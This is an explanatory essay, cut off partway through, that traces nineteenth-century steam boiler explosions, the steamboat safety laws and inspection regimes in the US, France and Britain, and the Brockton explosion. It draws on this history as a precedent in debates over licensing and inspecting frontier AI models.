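# Nineteenth-century steam boiler explosions as a precedent for AI safety regulation

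## Why steam boilers exploded and how the causes were found

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. In the first half of the nineteenth century, many American steamboats ran on high-pressure boilers, riveted iron cylinders that held steam at several times atmospheric pressure. Boiler explosions killed thousands of people in that period. One of the worst destroyed the steamboat *Moselle* at Fulton, beside Cincinnati, on 25 April 1838. The boat was less than a month old and was known for its speed. Ohio Memory's *The Steamboat Moselle Disaster* reports that its captain, Isaac Perrin, kept the boilers at full steam during a stop for passengers. All four exploded as the boat left the shore, according to the Indiana Historical Society's *Description of the Explosion of the Steamboat Moselle*. The Senate Committee on Commerce, reporting in 1840, put the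 dead at 120, while Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, give 151. The disaster pushed Congress to pass its first steamboat safety law later that year.

People who work on AI safety cite such disasters because steamboat builders put a powerful machine into wide use before anyone understood how it failed. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) wrote *A modular risk concept for complex systems* at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and now also assesses systems that include AI. They note that early laws held owners and captains responsible for explosions that neither knew how to prevent.

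Historians have pieced together the national death toll from newspapers and government reports, and their totals differ. McGeorge and Glomsrud repeat the common figure of 233 steamboat explosions and 2,562 deaths between 1816, when the boiler of the *Washington* burst on the Ohio, and 1848. Langlois and colleagues cite Louis Hunter, the standard historian of the western steamboat, who estimated 3,270 deaths for the same years. Even the lower figure may be too high. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, traces it to a steamboat captain who sent his own tally to the Commissioner of Patents in 1850, and notes that a 1993 recount found 2,221 deaths. Most of the explosions, 185 of about 230 by the count in Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, happened on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries.

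### The load on the wall

Western steamboats used high-pressure engines because they were light and cheap. According to *High-Pressure, Part I*, an essay on the western steamboat, a 24-horsepower high-pressure engine weighed half a ton, while a low-pressure engine of equal power weighed two tons and cost about twice as much to build. But the boilers on these boats had to hold steam at much higher pressure.

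How hard that steam pulls on the iron follows from a short calculation. Imagine a cylindrical boiler cut in half lengthwise. For each inch of its length, the steam pushes the halves apart with a force equal to the pressure times the diameter. Only two strips of wall, one on each side of the cut, hold them together. Dividing the force by the area of those strips gives the stress, which is the pull on each square inch of iron:

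stress = pressure × radius ÷ thickness

Langlois and colleagues describe a typical western boiler as about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, made of wrought iron a quarter of an inch thick. At a steam pressure of 110 pounds per square inch (psi), the stress in its wall (pressure × radius ÷ thickness) is 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 9,240 psi. If rust thins the plate to an eighth of an inch, the stress doubles to 18,480 psi at the same steam pressure, so a pressure gauge would show no change.

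Whether the thinned boiler survives depends on its factor of safety, which is the load at which a part would break divided by the load it is allowed to carry. Suppose the builder allowed a factor of three, so that the wall would break at a stress of 27,720 psi. Corrosion that halves the wall's thickness cuts the factor to 1.5. The engineer, the crewman who ran the engine, might then raise the steam pressure to 200 psi, the top of the range that Bernhardt reports as usual on the western rivers in the early 1850s. The stress in the wall rises to 33,600 psi, and the boiler bursts. Neither the corrosion nor the higher pressure would have burst it alone.

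Nobody could do this calculation with confidence, because nobody knew the strength of a given plate. The Senate committee had heard that two pieces of boiler iron of equal thickness and similar appearance could differ in strength by a factor of seven or eight. Some dealers stamped poor iron with false marks of quality. The strength of the seams was also uncertain. Early rolling mills made plates of up to about five feet by one, so a 32-foot boiler needed about seventy of them. When workers punched rivet holes out of line and then forced the rivets in, they left strains that no inspector could see. Bernhardt describes boilers so thin that their sides visibly "panted" as the engine valves opened and closed.

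The committee considered the hydrostatic test the only practicable way to find such defects. In this test, an inspector fills the boiler with cold water and pumps in more until the pressure is well above the boiler's working pressure. Cold water barely compresses, so a boiler that fails the test leaks or splits without much violence. In 1840 the law did not require the test, and inspectors seldom performed it.

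In a boiler under steam, the water is far hotter than its ordinary boiling point, and only the pressure keeps it liquid. If the wall splits, the pressure drops and part of the water turns to steam at once. Bernhardt quotes a contemporary estimate that a cubic foot of boiling water at 60 to 70 psi held as much energy as a pound of gunpowder. A western boiler held hundreds of gallons, and passengers often slept and dined directly above it.

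### Low water at the landing

Most engineers and scientists of the time thought low water was the main danger. Hot gases from the fire passed through the boiler in iron tubes called flues, and the surrounding water kept the flues from overheating. If the water fell below the top of a flue, the exposed iron could become red-hot and soften until the steam around it crushed the flue. Scalding water then shot out over anyone near the engine, often killing several people even when the boiler's outer shell stayed intact.

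Western boilers left little room for error in the water level. Bernhardt gives the usual depth of water over the flues as one inch, against six or seven in a low-pressure boiler and about fourteen in a locomotive. The engineer checked the level by opening small taps at different heights and watching whether water or steam came out. The Senate committee found that foam inside the boiler could throw the reading off by four to six inches, several times the usual depth over the flues. Glass gauges that stayed clear in steam became practical only around 1850. Boiler design could also increase the margin. In 1844 the Scottish engineer William Fairbairn and a partner patented a boiler with two narrow fire tubes in place of one wide one, which left room for much deeper water above them, according to Electric Scotland.

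Langlois and colleagues report that explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fire burning because letting the steam drop and raising it again took time, and the water boiled away without being replaced. The British record shows the same pattern. Of the 23 steamboat explosions that the Senate committee tabulated, 19 came while the vessel was stopping or at the instant the engine started. The committee believed that those boats all used low-pressure boilers, so high-pressure steam cannot be the whole explanation. The *Moselle* also fits the pattern, though its captain was holding full steam at a landing and pressure alone may have burst the boilers.

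Passengers could add to the danger by crowding to one side to watch the shore. Western boats carried several boilers side by side, connected by pipes, so when the deck tilted, water ran from the higher boilers into the lower ones. The iron flues on the high side became red-hot, and the water flowed back over them when the boat righted itself.

Crews knew that stopping was dangerous long before they could explain why. Some kept the paddle wheels turning slowly at the landing, or steamed in circles while small boats ferried passengers ashore, to keep the pump working. A feed pump with its own small engine solved the problem by supplying the boilers whether or not the boat was moving. Rivermen called it the "doctor" because it cured the ills of boilers. Owners widely adopted it in the years just before 1852, and Langlois and colleagues call it perhaps the most important safety improvement of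 the period.

### The safety valve and the men who tied it down

Every boiler was supposed to have a safety valve to protect against excess pressure. The valve is a plug over a hole in the boiler, held down by a weight that often hangs on a lever. When the steam pushes harder than the weight, the plug lifts and steam escapes. This works as long as the hole is large enough to release all the steam the fire can make and nobody adds to the weight.

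Engineers habitually added to the weight on the valve. Bernhardt explains this better than the reports of the time, which put much of the blame on recklessness and drink. A boat fighting a fast current needed sudden bursts of power. Without them it could be swept onto rocks or into another vessel, and many more people might drown than a boiler explosion would kill. Engineers therefore saw a valve that opened at the wrong moment as a hazard in itself. In 1817 a panel in Philadelphia recommended a second valve out of the engineer's reach, and the Senate committee was still recommending one 23 years later.

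### What the Franklin Institute tested

Physical causes were harder to settle because explosions tended to destroy the evidence and kill the witnesses. According to one theory, water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen on hot metal, and the hydrogen then exploded; survivors described a mysterious blue flame. Other theories attributed explosions to electricity, or to cold water "flashing" into steam inside an overheated boiler.

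In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, appointed a committee to investigate boiler explosions. The committee was short of money and planned only to send out questionnaires. That year an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* at Memphis killed perhaps sixty people, and the House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. Ingham's own investigators made no progress with steamboat owners, who told them that explosions were none of the government's business. Ingham then read about the Institute in a newspaper and offered to pay for experiments. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy and chemistry at the University of Pennsylvania, drew up a list of experiments costing about $1,500. Historians generally count the funding as the first federal grant for scientific research.

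Bache's group built two small boilers. One was a cylinder fourteen inches long with brass ends and glass walls, so the experimenters could watch the water inside. The other was iron, three feet long and a foot across, set in a brick furnace. Both had thermometers and gauges. The group also burst boilers in an abandoned quarry outside the city.

The committee first rejected the hydrogen theory. It concluded that water did not decompose inside a boiler in the way the theory required, and hot iron would in any case have taken up the oxygen, leaving none for the hydrogen to burn with. In the quarry, the experimenters raised the steam pressure gradually and the boiler still exploded, which disproved the belief, common among western steamboat men, that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion.

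The flash theory was right that low water was dangerous because water could flash into steam on red-hot iron, but wrong that the same would happen in overheated steam. When Bache's group sprayed water into overheated steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they added. Many engineers had expected the water to turn instantly into steam of enormous pressure. But steam holds little heat for its volume and water needs a great deal to boil, so the spray cools the steam more than it adds to it. Walter Johnson, the chemist who led the work on materials, dropped heated iron into water and found that nine pounds of iron could produce about a pound of steam. Bernhardt reports that Johnson calculated a resulting pressure of 906 psi for a typical boiler righting itself after a tilt. In the 42-inch boiler described above, that pressure would stress the wall to about 76,000 psi, more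 than eight times its stress at 110 psi.

Johnson also built a machine to pull samples of iron, steel and copper apart at high temperatures, the first such research in the United States. Related tests showed that repeated heating and cooling weakened metal that water did not cover. According to the historian of science William Whewell, other experiments measured how steam pressure rises with temperature, up to 346°F and a little over nine atmospheres. An engineer can use this relation to work out the pressure from a thermometer while steam is in contact with water at the same temperature. If the thermometer reads higher than the pressure gauge implies, the steam is overheating and water may not be covering the flues.

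The same reasoning lay behind the fusible plug, a piece of alloy meant to melt when a boiler overheated, releasing steam or sounding an alarm. French law had required plates of lead and tin on factory boilers since 1823. The Institute found that steam pressure squeezed some of the ingredients out of the softening alloy, and what remained no longer melted at the intended temperature. Bache put the alloy inside a closed metal tube, where it was exposed to the boiler's heat but not its pressure. The inventor Cadwallader Evans developed the idea into a "safety guard" that the Treasury had installed on hundreds of boats by 1855. It seems to have worked badly, and the engineers hated it and were rid of it by the early 1860s.

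### A slow education

The Institute sent its report on explosions to Congress in 1836 and its report on materials in 1837. Langlois and colleagues found that only 500 copies of the explosions report were printed, apart from its publication in the Institute's journal, and that few people on the rivers knew of it.

Lawmakers in Washington had not absorbed the findings of Bache's group either. The Senate committee's 1840 report is well informed about pumps, valves and French law, yet it repeats a claim the group had tested and found false, that spray thrown up into overheated steam is "instantly converted into steam" and helps to burst the boiler. In December 1840, Van Tyne's *Steamboat Accidents, Loss of Life, &c*, a list of disasters drawn up for a member of Congress, complained that the primary cause of such accidents was seldom known and that legislators had acted in ignorance of it. This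 fairly described what most people knew, but it was four years behind the research.

A second government study circulated the Institute's work more widely. Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, dated his report on boiler explosions 30 December 1848. It was published in 1849, with long abstracts of the Institute's work, in a print run of 10,000 copies. Langlois and colleagues call 1849 "arguably" a watershed in popular understanding. Their caution is sensible, because the print run doesn't show how many people read the report, and the doctor pump and the glass gauge were spreading at about the same time.

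Published explanations of boiler explosions did not reach every engineer. In December 1850 the *Knoxville* blew up at a New Orleans wharf, throwing one boiler through a neighbouring boat and into the ladies' cabin of the next. Thomas Haldeman, a captain who saw the explosion, wrote that a boy had come aboard that day selling Evans's pamphlet on the causes of explosions, and that the *Knoxville*'s engineer had turned him away, saying he understood his business and had no use for such books. Haldeman strongly believed in Evans's safety guard, so he had reason to like this story.

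## Government licences and inspection, from steamboats to AI models

When the *Knoxville* blew up in December 1850, a federal steamboat safety law had been in force for twelve years. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* on 7 July 1838, ten weeks after the *Moselle* disaster. The law required a steamboat to have a licence from the customs officer at its port, and the owner had to show a certificate of inspection to get one. The penalty for running without a licence was $500, half of which went to whoever reported it.

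### Inspectors without a standard

The 1838 Act required boiler inspections but did not define a safe boiler. The local federal judge appointed the inspectors, who had to be "skilled and competent" and could have no stake in making engines or boilers. Every six months an inspector examined a boat's boilers and certified his opinion on whether they were sound. The Act set no maximum pressure or minimum plate thickness, and it did not require a hydrostatic test.

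The owner paid $5 for each examination. Langlois and colleagues describe this fee as the inspector's only income from the job, so an inspector who turned boats away risked losing his customers. They add that many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law review note on AI regulation, writes that people who understood steamboat machinery had good reason to invest in it, which disqualified them from serving as inspectors.

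The rule requiring crews to open the safety valve at every stop, to keep the steam pressure down, may have made matters worse. The escaping steam lowered the water level in the boiler, and on most western boats the feed pump could not replace the lost water until the boat moved again.

The Act also relied on the courts. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. In a civil suit, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages. Langlois and colleagues write that Congress removed the evidence rule in 1852 at the owners' urging. But the 1852 text does not mention the rule, and Congress did not repeal the 1838 Act by name until 1871, so the rule may have formally remained in force.

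In 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce judged that the law had helped "in some degree" but not nearly enough. About 200 people had died in steamboat accidents the previous year, more than the average for earlier years.

### The Act of 1852

Congress passed a much stronger law on 30 August 1852, 33 days after the wreck of the *Henry Clay* killed at least seventy people on the Hudson. The boat caught fire and its pilot ran it ashore, although Lindsey calls the disaster an explosion and Frazier (2026), in *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation*, says that the boat sank. The wreck is therefore not evidence about boilers, but it may help to explain why the Act begins with fire precautions, pumps and lifeboats.

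The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts seven boiler explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the law. That toll is hard to reconcile with the data of Langlois and colleagues, which give 238 deaths for the whole of 1852 on the western rivers, where most explosions happened. White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, argues that the steamboat laws came from fear of sudden, random death and did not reflect a wider change in how Americans viewed regulation. The level of risk fits this argument, since Langlois and colleagues put deaths from boiler explosions, per mile travelled, in roughly the same range as car deaths for most of the twentieth century.

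In the new law, the U.S. Congress set 110 psi as the highest working pressure for a new boiler 42 inches across, made of good quarter-inch iron. Inspectors had to rate other high-pressure boilers by their strength compared with that one. Once a year they had to test each boiler at one and a half times its working pressure. The Act capped the test at 165 psi, so in effect no high-pressure boiler could work above 110 psi, though some western crews had been running theirs at 200 psi.

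The test raised the stress in the wall of the standard boiler from 9,240 psi to 13,860 psi. If rust had reduced a boiler's factor of safety to 1.5, the test would bring it to the point of bursting while it held cold water and no passengers were nearby. A boiler with a factor of 1.6 would pass, but could rust further before the next year's test.

The Act also dealt with the other known causes of explosions:

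- **Low water.** Boats needed pumps that could feed the boilers whether or not the boat was moving, and had to keep four inches of water over the flues, where one inch had been usual. Letting the water fall below three inches brought a $100 fine, with prison if an explosion followed.
- **Bad iron.** Manufacturers had to stamp every boiler plate with their name and the quality of the iron. Forging a stamp carried up to two years in prison.
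- **Tampering.** Inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach, as a Philadelphia panel had proposed in 1817.
- **Unskilled crews.** Engineers and pilots needed a licence, which lasted a year and which inspectors could revoke for negligence.

Owners still paid for inspection, between $20 and $35 a year depending on the size of the boat. (Langlois and colleagues write that the government took over the cost, but the Act's list of fees shows otherwise.) The money now went to the Treasury, and inspectors drew fixed salaries, so passing a bad boiler no longer helped an inspector keep his customers. Once a local board had refused a certificate, no other board could inspect the boat until the owner had fixed the fault. The board had to give its reasons in writing, and the owner could appeal to one of nine supervising inspectors, whom the President appointed. The nine met at least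 once a year to make the local boards work alike. Stein (1992), in *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*, notes that the boards' certificates had become fairly uniform by 1858.

### What happened to the explosion rate

Langlois and colleagues measured explosions and deaths on the western rivers per million person-miles, because river traffic was growing so fast that raw counts would hide any improvement. One person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile. The explosion rate fell by about 90% between 1825 and 1852, before the second law took effect.

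It then fell much further. Multiplying their rates by their traffic figures gives 103 explosions and 1,191 deaths from 1845 to 1852. The next eight years had 47 explosions and 578 deaths, although traffic was 72% higher.

To separate the law's effect from the existing trend, they fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. The factors were time, the average age of the fleet, the average number of people on a boat, and a "dummy" variable set to 0 before 1853 and 1 from then on. The dummy's coefficient measures any sudden shift in 1853 that the other factors do not explain. It was −1.049 for explosions and −1.755 for deaths. These are changes in logarithms, so the explosion rate was e^(−1.049), or about 0.35, times what it would otherwise have been, a fall of about 65%. The same calculation gives a fall of about 83% for deaths.

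The estimates are imprecise, with the published statistics implying 95% ranges of roughly 34% to 81% for the fall in explosions and 42% to 95% for the fall in deaths. A second model, designed for counts of events, nearly reverses the two results, with falls of 80% for explosions and 66% for deaths. The evidence on timing is firmer, because the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers moved the dummy variable back to 1848 or 1850. They also tested whether the whole relationship changed around 1852. Their reported value of 5.31 is an arithmetic error, but the value their own figures give, about 3.9, still passes the threshold of 2.71.

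A similar dummy variable for the 1838 law was never statistically significant, and its coefficient was not published. This is weaker evidence that the law failed than it seems, because with so few explosions a year the model cannot easily distinguish a modest effect from chance. Explosions on the western rivers fell from 14 in 1838 to 7 in 1839 while traffic grew by a fifth, and the rate never returned to its 1833–38 level, though it had been just as low in 1831 and 1832.

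Langlois and colleagues also projected the earlier trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the 1852 law. The actual explosion rate was 77% below the projection in 1853 (5 explosions rather than about 22) and 42% below it in 1860 (6 rather than about 10), and the gap fluctuated in between. If the projection is right, much of the improvement would have come without the law, but several years later.

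Other changes came at almost the same time. The doctor pump, the glass water gauge and wrought-iron boiler ends all spread around 1850, and the Commissioner of Patents had published his report on explosions in 1849. Boats were also passing from large groups of owners to single owners, who had more reason to watch their crews. The dummy variable picks up any abrupt change in 1853, whatever its cause. The law also hurried the adoption of pumps and gauges by requiring them, so their effects are hard to separate from the law's even in principle. Langlois and colleagues plausibly give most of the credit to the hydrostatic test, but every part of the Act took effect within a few months, so they cannot tell from their data which part worked.

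### The *Sultana* and central supervision

Their series covers only eight years under the new law, 1853 to 1860. On 27 April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, mostly Union soldiers released from Confederate prison camps. Lindsey puts the death toll at over 1,700, about three times the total for all the western boiler explosions in those eight years.

According to Lindsey, a boilermaker at first refused to patch the *Sultana*'s boiler without more extensive repairs, then gave in to pressure from the crew. Corruption in the contracts for carrying soldiers encouraged overloading. The 1852 Act already covered both problems, but enforcement failed. Licensed engineers had to report defects to the inspectors or lose their licences. For voyages of 500 miles or more, the inspection certificate limited the number of deck passengers, and the owner or master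 forfeited the fare and $10 for each passenger over the limit.

Congress passed an *Act further to provide for the Safety of the Lives of Passengers* in 1866, and in February 1871 replaced all the earlier steamboat safety laws with *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life*. The 1871 Act put a supervising inspector-general in charge of the system. The supervising inspectors, meeting as a board, could now make rules with the force of law once the Treasury Secretary approved them. The Act extended inspection to ferries, tugs and freight boats, and licensing to captains and chief mates. It also required each boat to carry a sealed instrument that recorded the highest steam pressure reached, so that a crew could not hide having run the boiler at too high a pressure between inspections.

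Boiler ratings also became more exact. Manufacturers had to stamp each plate with its measured strength, and the stress in a new boiler with single-riveted seams could not exceed a sixth of that figure, a factor of safety of six. For a 42-inch boiler of quarter-inch iron stamped at 60,000 psi, the rule allowed a stress of 10,000 psi and so a steam pressure of 119 psi. For the same boiler with plate stamped at 30,000 psi, the limit was about 60 psi. Under the 1852 rule, both boilers could have run at 110 psi if the inspector had judged the iron to be good.

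Historians and lawyers date the Steamboat Inspection Service differently because Congress built it in stages. Frazier dates it to 1838, when federal inspection began. Langlois and colleagues date it to 1852, when inspectors became salaried officials under national supervisors, and Lindsey to 1871, when the system got a single head.

### Specific rules or trying first

Lindsey concludes from these laws that AI regulation should set specific rules, put a central expert body in charge, and cover how people use the technology as well as how companies build it. Lindsey applies these lessons to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) to assess the risk of catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

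The bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Lindsey objects that training costs keep falling, and that the state could revise the computing threshold but not the cost threshold. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, took about 3% of the threshold number of operations and outscored frontier models from a few months earlier. The 1852 steamboat Act had a similar gap. It covered only passenger boats, and Congress took nineteen years to cover the rest.

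The explosion data best support Lindsey's first lesson. Explosions fell sharply after the 1852 Act set a pressure limit and required a boiler test. That fall came eighteen years before the 1871 Act, under local boards and nine supervisors, so it is not evidence for a single central authority. The *Sultana* disaster is better evidence for one, but it is a single case from the end of the Civil War. The case for regulating how boilers are used is stronger than Lindsey suggests, because the 1852 Act already provided for licensing engineers and punishing them for letting boiler water run low.

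Lindsey's comparison of SB 1047 with the 1838 Act is less convincing. Lindsey faults both for leaving the details until later. But the 1838 Act left them to individual inspectors, each with his own idea of safety, whereas SB 1047 would have given them to a state agency and an expert board. That is closer to the 1871 arrangement that Lindsey recommends.

Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He says America's habit has been to "try first and regulate later", letting a technology spread, responding to proven harms with rules that are easy to revise, and extending nationally only what works. The steamboat's benefits were very large. Sending 100 pounds of freight upstream from New Orleans to Louisville cost $5 in 1815 and 25 cents in 1860. Frazier accepts that many deaths were avoidable, and blames Congress for leaving a bad law in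 place for fourteen years. He wants AI laws to include expiry dates and measures of success. He praises Utah, which can exempt AI companies from some rules in return for information about how their products perform.

His advice about revising laws fits the record well, but his diagnosis of the 1838 Act does not. He says that Congress regulated engineers when it should have regulated boilers, but the Act required a boiler inspection every six months. However, the Act set no pressure limit and did not require inspectors to use the hydrostatic test, which was already known. Boiler explosions killed 1,557 people on the western rivers from 1839 to 1852, according to Langlois and colleagues, so the harm was proven well before Congress acted effectively.

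Frazier also warns that stricter rules might have meant fewer boats and higher fares, and calls the net result unknowable. River traffic grew by 36% in the eight years after the 1852 law, having more than doubled in the previous eight. Railways were taking business from the rivers in those years, so the slowdown cannot be attributed to inspection, though inspection may have contributed.

### Who licenses frontier models now

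No American law requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a frontier model. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but does not set up inspections.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the federal government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which makes Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) sets out the case that this amounts to licensing in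 practice.

If so, this licensing lacks the safeguards of 1852, when owners whose boats failed inspection got written reasons and could appeal, and passengers could read the boat's certificate on the wall. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more formal system that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Steamboat owners also had mixed motives. Langlois and colleagues report that western owners wanted a new inspection system before 1852 and pushed for the licensing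 of engineers, possibly to shift the cost of training onto the government and the engineers themselves. Even so, explosions fell sharply after the law they helped to bring about.

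## Insurers, engineering codes and independent inspectors

The steamboat Acts did not cover the boilers that powered factories and mills on land. European countries dealt with the same problem in different ways. *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* (Fressoz, 2025) compares France, where the state dictated how to build a boiler, with Britain, where owners made their own arrangements.

### A formula for the wall

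France began regulating boilers in 1823, when it had only a few hundred steam engines and none had yet caused an accident. The interior minister had heard about explosions in Britain and America, and banned high-pressure engines near homes. Industrialists objected, and a commission that included the scientists Laplace and Ampère worked out a compromise. Each boiler needed two fusible plates and a safety valve beyond the workers' reach. A state mining engineer in each *département* stamped these devices and came back once a year to inspect.

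In 1828 the government also fixed the minimum thickness of the boiler wall:

t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

Here t is the thickness in millimetres, d is the boiler's diameter in centimetres, and n is the steam pressure in atmospheres. Subtracting 1 allows for the air pressing on the outside. A boiler 80 cm across and working at 5 atmospheres needed a wall 0.018 × 80 × 4 + 3 = 8.76 mm thick.

The last 3 mm in the French formula allowed for wear and for the strength that iron lost in bending and heating. The rest of the thickness increases in proportion to pressure and diameter, which keeps the stress in the iron at about 4,100 psi whatever the size of the boiler. The American Act of 1852 allowed 9,240 psi. The standard American steamboat boiler, 42 inches across with a quarter-inch wall, could have worked at only about 26 psi under the French formula, compared with 110 psi under the Act.

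Fressoz puts the French factor of safety at ten, compared with the five that British engineers recommended. The French mining engineers did little to check maintenance, so they relied on walls thick enough to keep a boiler safe through years of corrosion.

Critics objected to the standard from the start. An industrial society in Mulhouse refused to lock up the second safety valve, because nobody could then check whether it had stuck. According to an engineering manual of 1830, obeying the rules protected owners in court, even though most accidents came from poor maintenance. Fressoz (2014) argues in *L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820* that the standard also moved blame onto workers, because if the state had certified a boiler as sound, the man tending it became the obvious suspect.

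In 1865 the government dropped both the thickness rule and the yearly visits by mining engineers. A decree of 1880 again required yearly inspections, inside and out, but did not specify who had to do them.

### Seventeen shillings for inspection

British factory owners argued that they already had every reason to avoid explosions and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Parliament held several inquiries but did not regulate boilers on land until 1902.

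In 1854 William Fairbairn and other Manchester industrialists founded the Manchester Steam Users Association, hoping to reduce explosions before the government intervened. Its engineers visited each member's boilers five times a year and gave advice on saving coal. Fairbairn refused to offer insurance because he thought owners who expected compensation would take less care. Few owners joined, and in the 1860s the association looked after fewer than 2,000 boilers. Its chief engineer had left in 1859 to help set up the Steam Boiler Insurance Company, which covered more than 10,000 boilers by 1865.

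The new company charged 17 shillings a year to inspect each boiler and 3 shillings to insure it, so most of the fee paid for preventing explosions. The low price of the insurance depended on the inspections. Insuring 10,000 boilers brought in £1,500 a year. In the 1860s about two in every 10,000 inspected boilers exploded each year, so the company could afford an average claim of £750, before expenses. At the national rate of about six in 10,000, it could have afforded only £250.

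The British insurers' inspectors did more than the French mining engineers, who came once a year, looked only at the outside of the boiler, and mostly checked that the required devices were in place. The British inspectors also examined the inside once a year, recorded how far corrosion had advanced, and proposed repairs. This partly answered Fairbairn's worry about careless owners, since an inspector would soon notice neglect. The insurers set their prices by the boiler's size and, above all, its age.

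They also pressed for laws that would make owners pay for injuries. An owner who owed his workers nothing after an explosion had less need for insurance.

### Careful owners and dangerous sawmills

In the 1860s, France and Britain both had about 6 explosions a year for every 10,000 boilers, while the rate among insured British boilers was about 2. Fressoz credits the insurers' inspections, but does not test whether careful owners, whose boilers would have exploded less often even without inspections, were more likely to buy insurance.

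A rough check against the national figures suggests that inspection had a real effect. Insurers covered roughly an eighth of British boilers in 1865 and half in the 1880s, and the national rate fell from 6 to 4.9. It would not have changed with the growth in coverage if insurers had merely attracted the careful owners. If inspection had cut the rate to 2 for every boiler it reached, the national rate should have fallen to about 4.3.

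But the French rate fell just as far over the same period, to 4.8, after the state had dropped its thickness rule and yearly visits. Some French owners were forming inspection associations on the Manchester model, and boilers may have been improving in both countries. The British rates are also uncertain, because nobody counted all the boilers. Inspection probably saved lives, but these figures cannot show how many.

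Fressoz gives these yearly rates for 1882–92:

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

Germany, which had the lowest rate, combined the French and British approaches. Its states required boiler inspections but accepted those done by owners' associations, the first of which began in Mannheim in 1866.

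The American explosion rate was about four times the British one. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), supports the American figure. It reports more than 2,000 explosions in the decade after the society's founding in 1880 and about 100,000 boilers in service by 1890, or roughly 20 explosions a year per 10,000 boilers.

Different rules explain only part of the gap. Many American boilers drove sawmills scattered through forests, where owners used cheap machinery and hardly anyone supervised it. In France, too, the mobile engines that threshed grain in the fields were more dangerous than factory boilers. The countries may also have counted differently. Britain and France had almost the same explosion rate, yet French explosions killed twice as many people, which could be because the British recorded more of the minor ones.

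### The boiler that passed

The United States had a boiler insurer from 1866, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Fressoz judges that it failed to attract customers and reduce risk as the British companies had. But its most famous failure involved a boiler it had insured and inspected for fourteen years.

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, bringing down much of the building on the people inside. Fire then spread through the wreckage. The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), an account in Hartford's own journal, counts 58 dead and 117 injured. (ASME dates the explosion to 10 March, but both The Locomotive and City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) give the 20th.)

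The factory kept the old boiler as a backup. According to the New England Historical Society, the chief engineer, David Rockwell, had started it up so that the newer boiler could be serviced. His wife later recalled that he had worried about it for months. Yet it was running at 80 psi, below its limit of 90. The boiler was six feet across with a wall three-eighths of an inch thick, so the stress in the plate was 80 × 36 ÷ 0.375, or 7,680 psi, far below the 60,000 psi stamped on the steel. Investigators also ruled out low water, because the fusible plug had not melted.

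The boiler's weak point was a lap joint, a seam in which the edge of one plate overlaps the next and rivets hold the two together. A crack can start on the hidden face between the plates and run far along the joint before it reaches the surface. Until then, an inspector cannot see it and no steam leaks out. Hartford's inspector had examined the inside of the boiler on 28 December 1904 and pronounced it perfectly safe.

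Hartford had an obvious interest in calling the crack undetectable, but two state inspectors and three inspectors from insurance companies agreed at the inquest that it was. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and said the moral blame lay with whoever devised this type of boiler. Civil courts ruled the company was not liable.

More frequent inspection would probably not have saved the factory. The remedy was to replace the lap joint with a butt joint, in which the plates meet edge to edge under a covering strip. In replies to *The Lynn Boiler Explosion Dec. 6, 1906* (M Austin, 2012), some steam enthusiasts argue that the real cause was punched rivet holes, which left the surrounding metal brittle, rather than the lap joint, which Britain went on using safely. Even if they are right, the ban on lap joints had a practical advantage, because an inspector can see what kind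 of seam a finished boiler has but not how the builder made the holes in it.

### A code with the force of law

Another lap-joint boiler exploded at Lynn, Massachusetts, in December 1906, and the governor raised the issue of boiler safety in his January 1907 address. The state passed a new inspection law that year. ASME dates the accompanying rules to 1906, which looks too early given the governor's speech. A five-member Board of Boiler Rules set technical limits, including a maximum of 25 psi for cast-iron boilers.

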